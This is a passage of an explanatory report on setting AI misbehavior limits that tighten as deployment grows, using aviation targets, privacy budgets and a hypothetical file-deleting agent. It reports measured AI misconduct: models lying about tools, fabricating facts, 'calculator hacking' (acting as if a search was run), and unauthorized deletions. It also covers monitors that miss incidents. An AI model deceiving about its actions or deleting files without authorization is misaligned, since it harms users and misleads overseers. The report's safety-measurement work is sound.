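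The tenfold goal later became a fixed total again. Eric Perrin, who led EUROCONTROL's safety team for SESAR, Europe's program to modernize air traffic management, told Airport Technology that the design target was to keep the number of accidents the same even if traffic increased. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, which runs the program, says its target is no increase in yearly fatal accidents with an air traffic contribution, "irrespective of traffic growth". The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *3.2 Performance ambition* calls for safety to improve continuously as traffic increases.

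### Targets that outran the evidence

Aviation as a whole has done roughly what the promise required. Brooker (2007), in *Air Traffic Management Safety Challenges*, reports that air travel typically doubled every decade for sixty years, while deaths among airline passengers and crew worldwide slowly declined, averaging about 1,100 a year over the last twenty of those years. An industry can therefore keep to a fixed total through decades of growth, at least at about 7% a year.

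But a good overall record does not show that any particular limit is being met. Brooker argues that safety targets for air traffic management had become extremely demanding while the evidence for judging them was still statistically incomplete. In the decade before Brooker wrote, commercial jets had 89 fatal accidents worldwide, and only two were mid-air collisions. The 29 countries in the 2008 draft reported 40 accidents with an air traffic contribution between 1999 and 2006, with only one in some years and ten in another. EUROCONTROL calculated a 95% range for the accident rate of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, so the top was about seven times the bottom. With a range that wide, writing a limit as 1.55 rather than 1.5 or 2 seems to imply more precision than the data support.

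Counting smaller incidents gives more data, but differences in reporting make the rates hard to compare. In *The European Single Sky Needs High Quality, Simple Incident Reporting*, Brooker (2006) compared reports of alerts from aircraft collision-avoidance systems in 2003. Belgium had 42 reports from 108,000 flight hours and France had 21 from 2 million, so Belgium's rate was 37 times France's. Brooker doubted that countries with such low rates were that much safer. AI companies would have the same problem if they relied on customers to report deleted files, since a company that made reporting harder would receive fewer reports and look safer.

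*Air traffic management accident risk, part 2* goes further and calls the 2001 requirement defective, partly because it lacked sound evidence from real hazards for its claims about its methods. There is also some reason to doubt how much numerical targets drive safety. Brooker describes how Britain, after several serious near misses, introduced a system that warns controllers of possible collisions. The chairman of the Civil Aviation Authority had asked what was preventing a collision and was not satisfied with the answer. The United States made collision-avoidance equipment compulsory on airliners after a 1986 collision over Cerritos, California. Neither decision came from a calculation against a target.

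These criticisms are strongest for very rare accidents. A company that expects hundreds of deletions a year can count them, but one that expects a disaster once in a thousand years has even fewer events to count than air traffic control does. For major changes, Brooker suggested asking whether the new system adds significant risk compared with the old one, which is easier than estimating an absolute rate. An AI developer could make that comparison when it replaces one model with another, but it would still have to account for growth in use separately.

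### Limits that stay put

Aviation also has limits that do not tighten with traffic. In European certification rules quoted in the 2008 draft, regulators started from a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours and attributed a tenth of those accidents to failures of the aircraft's systems. They concluded that such failures in a new design should cause no more than one serious accident per 10 million flight hours. This limit does not depend on a traffic forecast, so if airlines fly twice as many hours in aircraft that just meet it, they can expect twice as many of these accidents.

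In a similar case, US practice limits each satellite re-entry to a 1 in 10,000 risk of injuring or killing someone. With ten re-entries a year at that limit, the expected number of casualties is 0.001 a year. A very large constellation of short-lived satellites could produce 10,000 re-entries a year, which would raise the expected number to one a year even though every satellite complies.

A fixed rate is much easier to administer. An aircraft manufacturer can design to it without knowing how many aircraft its rivals will sell, and a satellite operator can show that one satellite complies without counting the rest. It also suits passengers, because the risk of their own flight doesn't depend on how many other people are flying. But people under the path of falling satellites are exposed to all of them, so their risk does depend on the number.

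### Forecasting the use of an AI model

To apply the European method to AI, a company chooses a period, forecasts its volume for that period and divides the budget by the forecast. The invented file agent has a budget of 1,000 deletions a year and currently handles 100 million tasks a year, which gives a limit of 10 deletions per million tasks. But its volume a year from now is very hard to predict.

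Published figures from 2026 show how widely growth rates can vary. Codex's weekly users grew more than sixfold between February and June. The user total OpenAI reported in September was 50% higher than ChatGPT's eleven months earlier, although that total may include other products. After a year of growth at the slower rate, the file agent would be running at about 156 million tasks a year. At the faster rate, it would be running at more than 21 billion.

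| Growth continues like | Limit in three months, per million tasks | Limit in one year, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total users, October 2025 to September 2026 | 9.0 | 6.4 |
| Codex, February to June 2026 | 2.6 | 0.046 |

The one-year limits differ by a factor of about 140. EUROCONTROL's lowest and highest growth scenarios for the 12 years from 2003 to 2015 would give limits that differ by less than 30%. Sixfold growth every four months would be a poor forecast for almost any product because it cannot last long, and Codex's desktop app had only just launched in February. User numbers are also an imperfect measure of task numbers, since people may give an agent more work once they trust it. Even so, a company that followed EUROCONTROL in preferring high-growth forecasts would have to either accept a limit it could not meet or choose a lower forecast just because it preferred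 it.

Looking only three months ahead reduces the gap to a factor of about 3.4, so the company could set its limit each quarter and plan for the high forecast, which would be demanding but perhaps possible. At the same pace, a budget of 250 deletions a quarter gives the same limit as 1,000 a year, so the shorter period doesn't change how much harm the company accepts.

Unlike EUROCONTROL, a developer can cap its own volume. If it sells access for at most 200 million tasks a year and enforces that cap, a limit of 5 per million keeps it within its budget without a forecast. The company then has to decide to raise the cap before volume can grow past it, instead of noticing the growth afterwards.

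When use grows quickly, the company also has to decide whether N is the number of tasks in the whole period or the annual pace at the end of it. Suppose the pace grows by a constant percentage each month, from 100 million tasks a year at the start of January to 1 billion at the end of December. The year's tasks add up to about 390 million, which gives a limit of 2.6 deletions per million tasks. A model at that rate would stay within the year's budget, but by the end of December it would be causing deletions at a pace of about 2,600 a year. EUROCONTROL avoided this problem by dividing by the traffic expected in the target year. The file company could use the pace it expects at the end of each quarter and accept a limit that is slightly too strict at the start.

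### Splitting the budget

A company with several products has to give each one a share of the budget, because the budget would not limit the company's total if every product could use all of it. The shares must add up to the total budget, and each product's limit is its share divided by its volume. EUROCONTROL warned for the same reason that the overall figure was not directly applicable to individual hazards.

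Aircraft regulators divided their allowance of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour equally among potentially catastrophic failures. They assumed, "arbitrarily" in their own word, that an aircraft has about 100 of these, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The newer air traffic scheme that Brüggen described likewise assumes 100 hazards for each control unit. Both numbers are conventions. If a system had 200 such failures, each at its limit, the total would be twice the allowance.

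Equal shares are simple but can waste effort. EUROCONTROL estimated that pilots were about 60 times as likely to fly a plane that was under control into the ground on landing approaches without precision guidance as on approaches with it. It noted that installing guidance at more airports might do more good than reducing the already small risk on guided approaches.

Suppose the file company's desktop agent handles 900 million tasks a year and its server agent handles 100 million. Splitting the 1,000 deletions by volume gives both agents a limit of 1 per million. If the company can cheaply get the desktop agent down to 0.6 per million but can't get the server agent below 3, it could allow the desktop agent 540 deletions and the server agent 300, and keep the remaining 160 in reserve for unforeseen causes. Server customers would then face five times as much risk per task as desktop customers,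 so the company should check that this stays within any cap on the risk to each customer.

### How fast the limit should fall

A fixed total makes the limit fall as 1 / N, but this is only one member of a family. With L₀ as the limit at a starting volume N₀, the family is:

limit = L₀ × (N₀ / N)ᵏ

The exponent k sets how much of the growth the model has to absorb by becoming safer. At k = 1 the total stays fixed, and at k = 0 the rate does. The square-root budget from the previous section corresponds to k = ½. For the file agent, starting at 10 deletions per million and 100 million tasks a year, three choices of k give these results:

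| k | Limit after tenfold growth, per million tasks | Deletions allowed a year | Limit after hundredfold growth, per million tasks | Deletions allowed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 100,000 |
| ½ | 3.2 | 3,200 | 1 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

A company might choose a value below 1 because it expects to handle more incidents as it grows, or because it doubts that its engineers can reduce the misbehavior rate as fast as 1 / N falls. The second reason is weaker, because it means choosing the limit to fit the model.

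A limit can also fall on a fixed schedule instead of as use grows. Brooker describes a British method that set its target by projecting the historical improvement in accident rates to a future year. In aviation, the result may be close to a fixed total number of accidents. The overall accident rate fell by about 4.5% a year in the data that EUROCONTROL examined for its navigation targets, so with traffic growing at 3.7% a year, the number of accidents would slowly decline. Such a schedule does not need a volume forecast, but it would help little with a product whose use grows tenfold in three months, because the rate would have to fall by 90% in that time to keep the total constant.

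Most companies would probably prefer to lower the limit in steps, because engineers can't work to a limit that changes daily. If each step covers a doubling of volume and the company sets the limit for the top of the step, the file agent's limit would be 5 per million from 100 million to 200 million tasks a year, 2.5 per million up to 400 million, and so on. Expected deletions would never exceed 1,000 a year, and the limit would never be more than twice as strict as necessary. If use grew as fast as Codex's did in early 2026, the company would reach a new step about every seven weeks. Tenfold steps would last about five months each, but the limit would fall from 10 to 1 per million as soon as use passed 100 million tasks a year, which would give a company just below that line a strong reason to undercount its tasks.

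The rule should also cover what happens when use declines. Under B / N, a company whose volume fell by half could let its model misbehave at twice the rate. Basing the limit on the highest volume reached so far would prevent this, but a brief spike would then tighten the limit permanently. The highest volume over the past year may be a better basis.

For some hazards, even a 1 / N limit understates how much the system has to improve. Fowler, Perrin and Pierce wrote in *2020 Foresight* that a 1.7-fold increase in European air traffic would require a threefold cut in the risk per flight for most types of accident related to air traffic management, roughly the square of the increase. The square is easiest to understand for collisions, since each involves two aircraft. With 1.7 times as many flights, there are about 2.9 times as many pairs that could meet. Controllers would have to become about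 2.9 times as good at keeping aircraft apart to hold the number of collisions steady, even though the risk per flight would fall only by a factor of 1.7.

AI agents that work alone don't have this problem, but agents that share a drive may. If some deletions happen because two agents reorganize the same folder at once, the misbehavior rate will rise as more agents run, while the limit falls. A company could then exceed its limit well before the crossing volume it calculated from its early tests.

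### When even one incident is too many

For the worst kinds of misbehavior, a company may prefer to cap the chance that any incident happens at all. Call that cap α. If each episode goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that none of N episodes goes wrong is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times. The requirement is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ ≤ α

Solving for p gives:

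p ≤ 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

When N is large, this is almost exactly:

p ≤ −ln(1 − α) / N

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The limit has the same form as B / N, with −ln(1 − α) in place of the budget, so it also halves when volume doubles. For small α, −ln(1 − α) is nearly equal to α. A 1% chance of any incident corresponds to a budget of 0.01005 expected incidents, and a 10% chance to 0.105. The difference grows as α rises, and a budget of one expected incident corresponds to a 63% chance of at least one.

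For the agent that could disable a hospital's records system, a yearly cap of 1 in 1,000 at a billion tasks a year gives a limit of about one failure in a trillion tasks, far stricter than the company could confirm by testing alone. If failures are not independent, the company can instead use α / N, the yearly cap divided by the number of tasks. This limit is always strict enough because the chance of at least one incident can never exceed the expected number of incidents. For small α, it is almost the same as the limit that assumes independence.

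The company must also decide how long the promise lasts. A 1% chance each year grows to about 9.6% over ten years if the years are independent. To keep the chance at 1% for the whole decade, the company would have to divide that 1% by the number of tasks it expects in those ten years, which is especially hard to forecast. It could instead allow about a 0.1% chance each year and recalculate the limit per task as its volume changes.

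## Keeping account of how much of the budget is used

A limit set in January rests on a forecast, and by July the company can see how wrong the forecast was. It also knows roughly how many incidents its model has already caused. A *risk ledger* is a running record of how much of the budget the company has used and how much remains. With it, the company can recalculate the limit for the rest of the period:

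limit for the rest of the period = (budget − incidents so far) / episodes still expected

Suppose the company with the hypothetical file agent began the year expecting 250 million tasks. Its budget of 1,000 deletions then gave a limit of 4 per million tasks, and its model deleted files at exactly that rate. Use grew faster than expected, and by the end of June customers had run 150 million tasks, with 600 deletions. The company now expects another 400 million tasks before the year ends. It has 400 deletions left in its budget, so the limit falls to 1 per million.

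| Date | Deletions so far | Tasks still expected this year | Limit for the rest of the year, per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1 | 0 | 250 million | 4.0 |
| April 1 | 200 | 300 million | 2.7 |
| July 1 | 600 | 400 million | 1.0 |

If the company had known in January that it would handle 550 million tasks, the limit would have been 1.8 per million all year. The ledger still keeps the total to 1,000, but later tasks have to meet a stricter limit because earlier ones were held to a looser one.

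Delay makes this much worse. If the model keeps deleting files at 4 per million tasks, it will use up the 400 deletions left in the budget in 100 million tasks, or by about the middle of August if use is even. If engineers need six weeks to prepare a fix, the model will cause about 370 more deletions in that time, leaving about 30 for the last 308 million tasks. The fix would then have to bring the rate down to 0.1 per million, when 1 per million would have been enough on July 1.

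For common incidents, the company can enter the number it counts. For the rarest classes, it has to enter expected incidents, N × p, using its best estimate of the rate. The agent that could disable a hospital's records system, for example, has a budget of 0.001 incidents a year. After six months without an incident, a count would show the whole budget unused, whether the yearly risk was one in a thousand or one in ten.

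### Incidents that nobody recorded

If the company's monitor catches only 80% of deletions, it will have recorded 480 by the end of June, not 600. The correction is simple when the company knows what share it catches:

estimated incidents = recorded incidents / share caught

Here that is 480 / 0.8, or 600 deletions. Without the correction, the company would think it had 520 deletions left and set a limit of 1.3 per million. A model that exactly met this limit would cause 520 more deletions, for a total of 1,120. The monitor would record only 896 of them, so the company would report that it had stayed within budget for the year.

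It is harder to find out what share of deletions the monitor catches. Auditing a random sample of tasks would be slow, since a million tasks contain only about four deletions. The company could plant deletions of dummy files and see how many the monitor finds, though planted cases may be easier to spot than real ones. It could also compare the monitor's catches with an independent source, such as customer reports. If customers report 300 deletions and the monitor caught 240 of those, it probably catches about 80% of all deletions. But the true share is lower if customers mostly notice large losses and the monitor finds those more easily than small ones.

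If the monitor catches somewhere between 60% and 90% of deletions, the 480 recorded deletions represent between 533 and 800 actual ones, and the limit for the rest of the year is between 0.5 and 1.2 per million. A cautious company would use the lower limit until it had better evidence.

There is some evidence that monitoring often misses AI failures. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, classified 36 publicly documented failures and found that 19 had set off no monitoring alert. People discovered these 19 through audits, manual reviews or complaints. The sample includes only failures that somebody eventually noticed and made public, so it can't show how many went unnoticed. It also mixes very different systems, so a company couldn't use the 19-in-36 rate to correct its own records.

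Late discovery causes a similar error. The median time to detection in Bajaj's public cases was 3 days, but it was 30 days for the five in which the evaluation system had failed. A company that closes its June account on July 1 would leave out most incidents of that kind. It should keep each month's account open for a while and add incidents discovered late to the month in which they happened.

Monitors also raise false alarms. One that wrongly reports a deletion once in a million tasks would add 150 false entries to the record over the 150 million tasks of the first half-year, so someone has to confirm the reports. When the company improves its monitor, the number of recorded deletions will go up even if the model hasn't changed. Each entry therefore needs to state what share of deletions the monitor was catching at the time.

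### Privacy budgets

Statisticians who publish data about people have kept accounts of this kind for years. *Differential privacy* limits what anyone can learn about one person from published statistics, usually by adding random noise to each number. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that large technology companies and the US Census Bureau have used it successfully, but that a lack of standards can make it hard to use well.

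The accounting has to be cumulative because someone who combines several harmless numbers can learn something that none of them reveals alone. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the example of an employer that pays for health insurance and may see how many of its employees are receiving prenatal care. That number reveals little about anyone, but if it goes up by one on the day a new employee joins, the employer can guess that she is pregnant.

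A parameter called ε (epsilon) measures the privacy loss from each query, meaning each question that an analyst asks of the data. Including or excluding one person's data can change the probability of any given answer by at most a factor of e^ε. Under *basic composition*, the losses add up, so k queries with a loss of ε each have a total loss of kε. An organization that wants to keep the total fixed has to divide it among the queries:

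allowance per query = total privacy loss / k

This is B / N with queries in place of episodes. If there are ten times as many queries, each gets a tenth of the allowance, so the organization has to add ten times as much noise to every answer.

A less strict rule allows more loss per query, in exchange for a small chance that the total loss will exceed the stated amount. *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy* (2015) credits Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan with this rule, called *advanced composition*. Under it, the total loss grows roughly with the square root of the number of queries, k, so the allowance per query falls roughly as 1 / √k. Going from 100 queries to 10,000 cuts the allowance by a factor of about 10, compared with 100 under basic composition.

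The saving is possible because the worst case is so unlikely. In Steinke's example, the full loss occurs only if the random noise in all k answers points the same way, which has a probability of 1 in 2ᵏ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten queries. Usually some answers push an observer toward the truth and others away from it, so the losses partly cancel.

No task restores a file that another task deleted, so deletions don't cancel out, and their expected number grows in direct proportion to the number of tasks. A company that wants its limit to fall with the square root of volume therefore can't use advanced composition to justify it and needs another reason, such as a larger support team.

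### Looking at a trial more than once

A clinical trial of a new drug typically accepts a 5% chance of finding an effect when the drug does nothing. Researchers also want to check the results before the trial ends, so that they can stop early if the drug is clearly working or doing harm. But each check adds another chance of a false positive. If they test at the 5% level at each of five evenly spaced checks, the overall chance of a false positive rises to about 14%.

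*Alpha spending*, which the statisticians Gordon Lan and David DeMets introduced in 1983, treats the 5% as a budget for the whole trial. Before the trial starts, the researchers decide how much of the budget they can use by the time they have a given fraction of the data. One possible schedule multiplies 5% by the square of that fraction, which allows 1.25% by the halfway point and the full 5% by the end. The researchers can add or skip a look without breaking the schedule, provided the results so far didn't influence that choice.

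If every look is equally strict, ten looks can each use a level of about 1.1%. This is more than the 0.5% from dividing 5% by ten, because later looks reuse the data from earlier ones, so the chances of error overlap. By contrast, each task a file agent performs has its own chance of a deletion.

A company could use a similar schedule for its incidents. If it released its budget in proportion to its expected tasks, it could have used 600 deletions after 150 million of 250 million tasks, and the file agent would have been exactly on schedule in June. With the squared schedule, it could have used only 360 by that point. This would have required a better model from the start, but it would have left 640 deletions for the 400 million tasks still to come. A company that expects its product to grow has good reason to hold back part of its budget like this.

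Suppose an auditor tests each month's deletions separately for signs that the model has become worse, and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time. If the model never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm over 12 months is about 46%. Dividing the 5% by 12 brings the yearly chance below 5%, but each monthly test then requires stronger evidence to raise an alarm, so it will miss real changes more often.

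### Error budgets that grow with traffic

Engineers who run large online services also budget for failure, but differently. They set a *service-level objective*, such as 99.9% of requests succeeding, and the other 0.1% is the *error budget*. They can take risks, such as releasing new features, until the budget runs out, and then they concentrate on reliability.

Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, extend this method to the decisions of AI agents:

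error budget = (1 − service-level objective) × number of decisions

They count invented or unauthorized actions, policy breaches and cost overruns against the budget, along with ordinary failures. They also propose giving agents more freedom to act alone while plenty of the budget remains, and sending more of the agents' work to human reviewers as the budget runs low.

Because the budget is a share of decisions, it grows with use. If the file company set an objective of 99.999% of tasks without an unauthorized deletion, it would allow 1,000 deletions in 100 million tasks and 10,000 in a billion. A model that used 40% of its budget at the lower volume would still use 40% at the higher one, so its agents would face no new restrictions while deleting ten times as many files without authorization. To hold the total allowed at 1,000, the company would have to raise the objective to 99.9999%.

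A fixed failure rate is a sensible promise for online services because a failed request usually delays one user by a few seconds, and the user can try again. The number of failures matters less than whether each user finds the service reliable. A fixed rate is less suitable for incidents whose combined effects fall on other people or on a support team of fixed size.

### Recent proposals for AI

Bajaj's proposed failure budgets for AI systems are also rates. They allow 1 failure per 1,000 requests for critical decisions such as credit or medical triage, 5 for customer-facing systems, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. A critical failure counts as three failures and a minor one as half a failure. If each of the file agent's deletions counted as two failures, the customer-facing budget would allow 250,000 deletions in 100 million tasks and 2.5 million in a billion.

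Bajaj demonstrates the method only on an invented financial company, and one of the results is wrong. The company's credit system handles 100,000 requests in a month and has two failures, which count as five after weighting. Bajaj lists this as 50% of the budget, with a warning status. By the formula in the same work, five weighted failures in 100,000 requests use only 5% of a budget of 1 per 1,000, so the status should be healthy. This kind of error is easy to make when a budget is expressed as a rate, and a budget of 100 weighted failures for the month would have been easier to check.

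Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, come closer to a falling limit. Their system would watch an AI system's interactions, continually estimate the risk that comes from its data, hardware and models, and intervene when a risk seems too high. Each of the three sources has its own risk budget. The operator also chooses δ (delta), the acceptable chance that any of the three will exceed its budget at any step over a planned number of steps, T. If the operator divides this chance evenly, then:

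allowed chance of exceeding one budget at one step = δ / 3T

With δ at 5%, the allowance is about 1 in 60,000 for 1,000 steps and 1 in 600,000 for 10,000 steps. It works even if failures are related, as does α / N, the yearly cap divided by the number of tasks.

However, the budgets themselves don't tighten. They cap the risk at each step and don't get used up, so an AI system could stay just under them for ten times as many steps and do about ten times as much expected harm. The guarantee also holds only if the system underestimates the chance of exceeding a budget by no more than the allowance itself, which for 10,000 steps would require an error below 1 in 600,000. Banerjee and Raju say they have not yet tested the system experimentally, and the numbers in their medical assistant example are illustrative.

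| Method | What it rations | Allowance for each unit when the number of units grows tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ledger | Incidents in a period | One tenth |
| Differential privacy, basic composition | Privacy loss | One tenth |
| Differential privacy, advanced composition | Privacy loss, with a small chance of exceeding the total | About a third |
| Alpha spending, from one look to ten equally strict ones | Risk of a false positive | About a fifth |
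| Error budgets, including those of Telukunta and colleagues | A share of requests or decisions | Unchanged |
| Bajaj's failure budgets | Weighted failures per 1,000 requests | Unchanged |
| Banerjee and Raju's even division | The chance of exceeding a risk budget | One tenth |

Privacy budgets, alpha spending and ordinary error budgets have been used for years, but the versions for AI have much less support. Telukunta and colleagues say they have run their recommended mechanisms in large companies, but their published studies cover past agent failures, the available tools and the maturity of existing deployments. Those studies can show that companies lack good controls, but not that adjusting an agent's freedom to its remaining error budget prevents incidents.

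### Incidents that arrive together

Whether incidents are independent doesn't affect the expected total, but it does affect how much the total varies from year to year. Suppose all of the file agent's deletions come from faulty software updates, each faulty update deletes 1,000 customers' files, and the company expects an average of one faulty update a year. The expected total is then 1,000 a year, which is exactly the budget. If the faulty updates occur independently of each other, about 37% of years will have no deletions and about 26% will have at least 2,000.

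If the first six months of a year pass without a faulty update, the ledger will be misleading. It will still show 1,000 deletions available, and the company might decide it can accept a worse model even though the chance of a faulty update hasn't changed. It would be safer to set aside part of the budget for failures with a common cause, and to subtract the expected loss from the ledger each month whether or not anything goes wrong.

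One bad update can use up a whole year's budget very quickly. In the second half of its year, the file agent handles about 2.2 million tasks a day. An update that made it delete files in one task out of every 2,000 would cause about 1,100 deletions in a day. If the company first released the update to 1% of its traffic, the same day would cost about 11. The loss from a single fault is roughly:

loss = tasks per day × share of tasks affected × failure rate × days until someone stops it

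Growth raises the damage from each faulty update even if the company makes no more of them than before. To keep the loss from one fault the same when use grows tenfold, the company has to notice faults ten times as fast or start each release with a tenth of the previous share of use.

Agents can also fail together because they run on the same model or read the same files. Telukunta and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which one agent mistakes a harmless login problem for a stolen password. It writes this conclusion to a shared store, and other agents rely on it and lock users across the company out of their accounts. A dashboard that checks each agent separately would show them all as healthy.

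Chain reactions can also raise the expected total if the company measured its misbehavior rate on agents working alone. Telukunta and colleagues define k as the average number of further failures that each failure triggers, and want designers to keep it below 1 even under the heaviest load. If k stays constant along the chain, each original failure leads to an average total of 1 / (1 − k) failures, including itself. A rate of 4 deletions per million tasks when agents are tested alone then becomes 8 per million in use if k is 0.5, and 40 per million if k is 0.9. Dependence therefore leaves the expected total unchanged only if p already includes the failures that agents cause in one another.

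### Resets, carry-over and new versions

A budget that resets too often does little to limit the total. *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017) found that Apple's system allowed a privacy loss of up to 16 a day across four applications and renewed the allowance every day. The total could therefore grow by 16 for each day since a user had opted in, reaching 5,840 after a year. Even a loss of 16 is large, because one person's data could make some result almost 9 million times as likely. The loss from each item of data was only 1 or 2, which would have looked much more reassuring on its own.

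The file company would have the same problem if it started a new budget of 1,000 deletions with each release.

Even with a yearly reset, the company could cause 1,000 deletions in December and another 1,000 in January, leaving its support team to handle 2,000 in two months. A rolling budget prevents this by allowing no more than 1,000 deletions in any 12 consecutive months. It is a little harder to administer, because the number allowed each month depends on how many deletions happened in the same month a year earlier.

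Whether unused budget should carry over depends on why the company chose the total. If it chose 1,000 because its support team can repair that many losses in a year, a quiet year doesn't help the team in the next one, and the unused part should expire. If the company is limiting cumulative harm over a longer time, carry-over makes more sense and removes the temptation to use up the budget in December. The ICRP's dose limit for workers allows limited carry-over by setting a five-year average with a higher cap for any single year. A file company with a similar rule could allow 5,000 deletions over five years and no more than 2,500 in a single year.

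Overspending should carry over in either case. If the company causes 1,200 deletions this year and starts the next with a fresh 1,000, the extra 200 have no consequences. Starting with 800 would at least hold the two-year total to 2,000. Carrying over the full excess may be impractical after a large overrun, since a company that caused 5,000 deletions after one bad update would have no budget for the next four years. Its regulator might prefer to spread the reduction over a longer period, with a written explanation of what went wrong.

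When a new model replaces an old one, the company should carry over the ledger's balance but not the old misbehavior rate. The 600 files that customers lost before July still count against the budget, so the new version has only 400 deletions left. But the old version's rate of 4 per million is weak evidence of how often the new one will fail, so the company has to use estimates from pre-release testing until it has enough experience with the new version in use.

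Old and new versions often run side by side because some customers are slow to switch. Suppose the new version deletes files 0.5 times per million tasks, below the limit of 1 per million. The company could still exceed its remaining 400 deletions if too many customers stay on the old version, which deletes files 4 times per million tasks. To stay within the 400, it can run at most about 57 million of the remaining 400 million tasks on the old version. It would need to move about 86% of the work to the new version from the first day of July, and every week of delay would raise that share.

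## Testing whether a model meets a falling limit

Suppose a company's limit has dropped to one deletion per million tasks. Before it releases a new version of its agent, it needs evidence that the new version meets that limit. This evidence gets harder to collect as deployment grows, because the limit falls and a lower limit takes more tests to verify.

### How many clean tests a limit requires

Suppose the company runs n test tasks and sees no deletions. If the true misbehavior rate is p and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can rule out any rate that would have made a clean result very unlikely, say less than 5%. The highest rate that it can't rule out solves this equation:

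(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When n is large, the solution is almost exactly −ln(0.05) / n. Since −ln(0.05) is 2.996, this gives the *rule of three*: after n independent, representative tests without a failure, the rate is below about 3 / n with 95% confidence.

A well-known figure for autonomous cars fits the rule. American drivers have about one fatality per 100 million miles. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) report in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* that autonomous cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they do no worse.

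To show that a model meets a limit of B / N, the company needs 3 / n to be no higher than B / N, so:

tests needed = 3N / B

The company therefore has to test a constant share of its volume, 3 / B, where B is the yearly budget. With a budget of 1,000 deletions a year, the share is 0.3%, which means 300,000 tests at launch and 3 million after tenfold growth. Severe kinds of misbehavior have smaller budgets, so the required share quickly becomes impossible to test.

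| Kind of misbehavior | Budget per year | Tests as a share of volume | Tests at 100 million tasks a year | Tests at 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorized deletion | 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 | 3 million |
| Permanent deletion | 50 | 6% | 6 million | 60 million |
| Disabling a hospital's records system | 0.001 | 3,000 times the volume | 300 billion | 3 trillion |

Each of Broadwater's chatbot tests used about 1,800 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), including those used by an automatic judge. At that rate, 3 million tests would take 5.4 billion tokens. An agent that reads folders and runs commands would use far more tokens per task, and the company would have to give it a disposable copy of a drive for each task.

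Requiring zero failures also rejects many good models. A model that deletes files 4 times per million tasks is well within a limit of 10 per million, but it has a 70% chance of deleting something in 300,000 tests. If the company instead runs about 1.7 million tests and allows up to 10 deletions, it gets the same 95% assurance, and this model passes about 92% of the time. The company should set the number of tests and allowed failures in advance and count every attempt, because each rerun of a failed test adds another chance of a wrong result, as does each extra check of the data during a clinical trial.

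The rule of three also assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. Broadwater's tests repeated the same 90 prompts, so they provide little evidence about the millions of other things people ask. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows that assuming independence can give the most optimistic confidence consistent with an assessor's beliefs. Without that assumption, the confidence an assessor could safely claim rose at first with each failure-free test, then fell toward zero. This can happen because a very long run without failures may mean only that the tests are too much alike.

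A test suite's *testing floor* is the lowest misbehavior rate it can detect or rule out. When n tests find no misbehavior, the floor is about 3 / n. If the suite stays the same size, a limit that falls as use grows will eventually drop below that floor.

### Simulating a release with old conversations

OpenAI has tried to make its tests representative by building them from real conversations. The method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* has five steps:

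1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
2. Have the new model write the next response.
3. Search these responses automatically for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. Count each known kind with a grader, which is another model with fixed instructions. The resulting rates are the forecast.
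5. After release, run the same graders on real conversations with the new model, and compare.

OpenAI's researchers used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They tracked 20 categories, 11 for harmful content such as hate and 9 mostly for misconduct such as lying about tools. They left out business customers, Codex and conversations with attached files, so the results apply mainly to ordinary chat.

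Across 60 comparisons from three of the releases, the forecasts generally fell within a factor of two to five of the observed rates. Among harmful-content categories whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, made of prompts that had already caused problems, did so in 7.

Some individual forecasts for GPT-5.4 were much better than others. The rates here are per 100,000 responses:

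| Misbehavior | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted a sharp fall to 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the rate tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast.

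OpenAI's researchers preregistered three hypotheses for GPT-5.4, filing them publicly before looking at the outcomes. After the model's release, they improved the simulation and froze new forecasts, still without having seen the outcomes. The main hypothesis was that the simulation would beat the simplest forecast, which assumes that every rate stays where it was for the previous model. That hypothesis failed, with the simulation doing better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on the average score (p = 0.66).

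The second hypothesis was that the simulation would beat forecasts based on the older tests. It did in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, so they don't count this as confirmation. The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misbehavior would occur in more than about 0.003% of responses, and the evidence was consistent with it.

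The failure of the main hypothesis counts less against the simulation than it seems to, because many rates hardly changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which made the old model's rate a hard forecast to beat. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by at least half, the simulation was closer than the old rate in 8. Still, a company that replaces one model with a close relative should treat the old model's rate as a serious forecast and compare it with the simulated one.

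With errors of this size, a model can exceed its budget even when the forecast is within it. Suppose the file company forecasts 0.5 deletions per million tasks against a limit of 1. If the forecast is too low by a factor of five, the true rate is 2.5 per million, and a billion tasks bring 2,500 deletions. To stay within the limit despite such an error, the company would need a forecast of 0.2 per million or lower.

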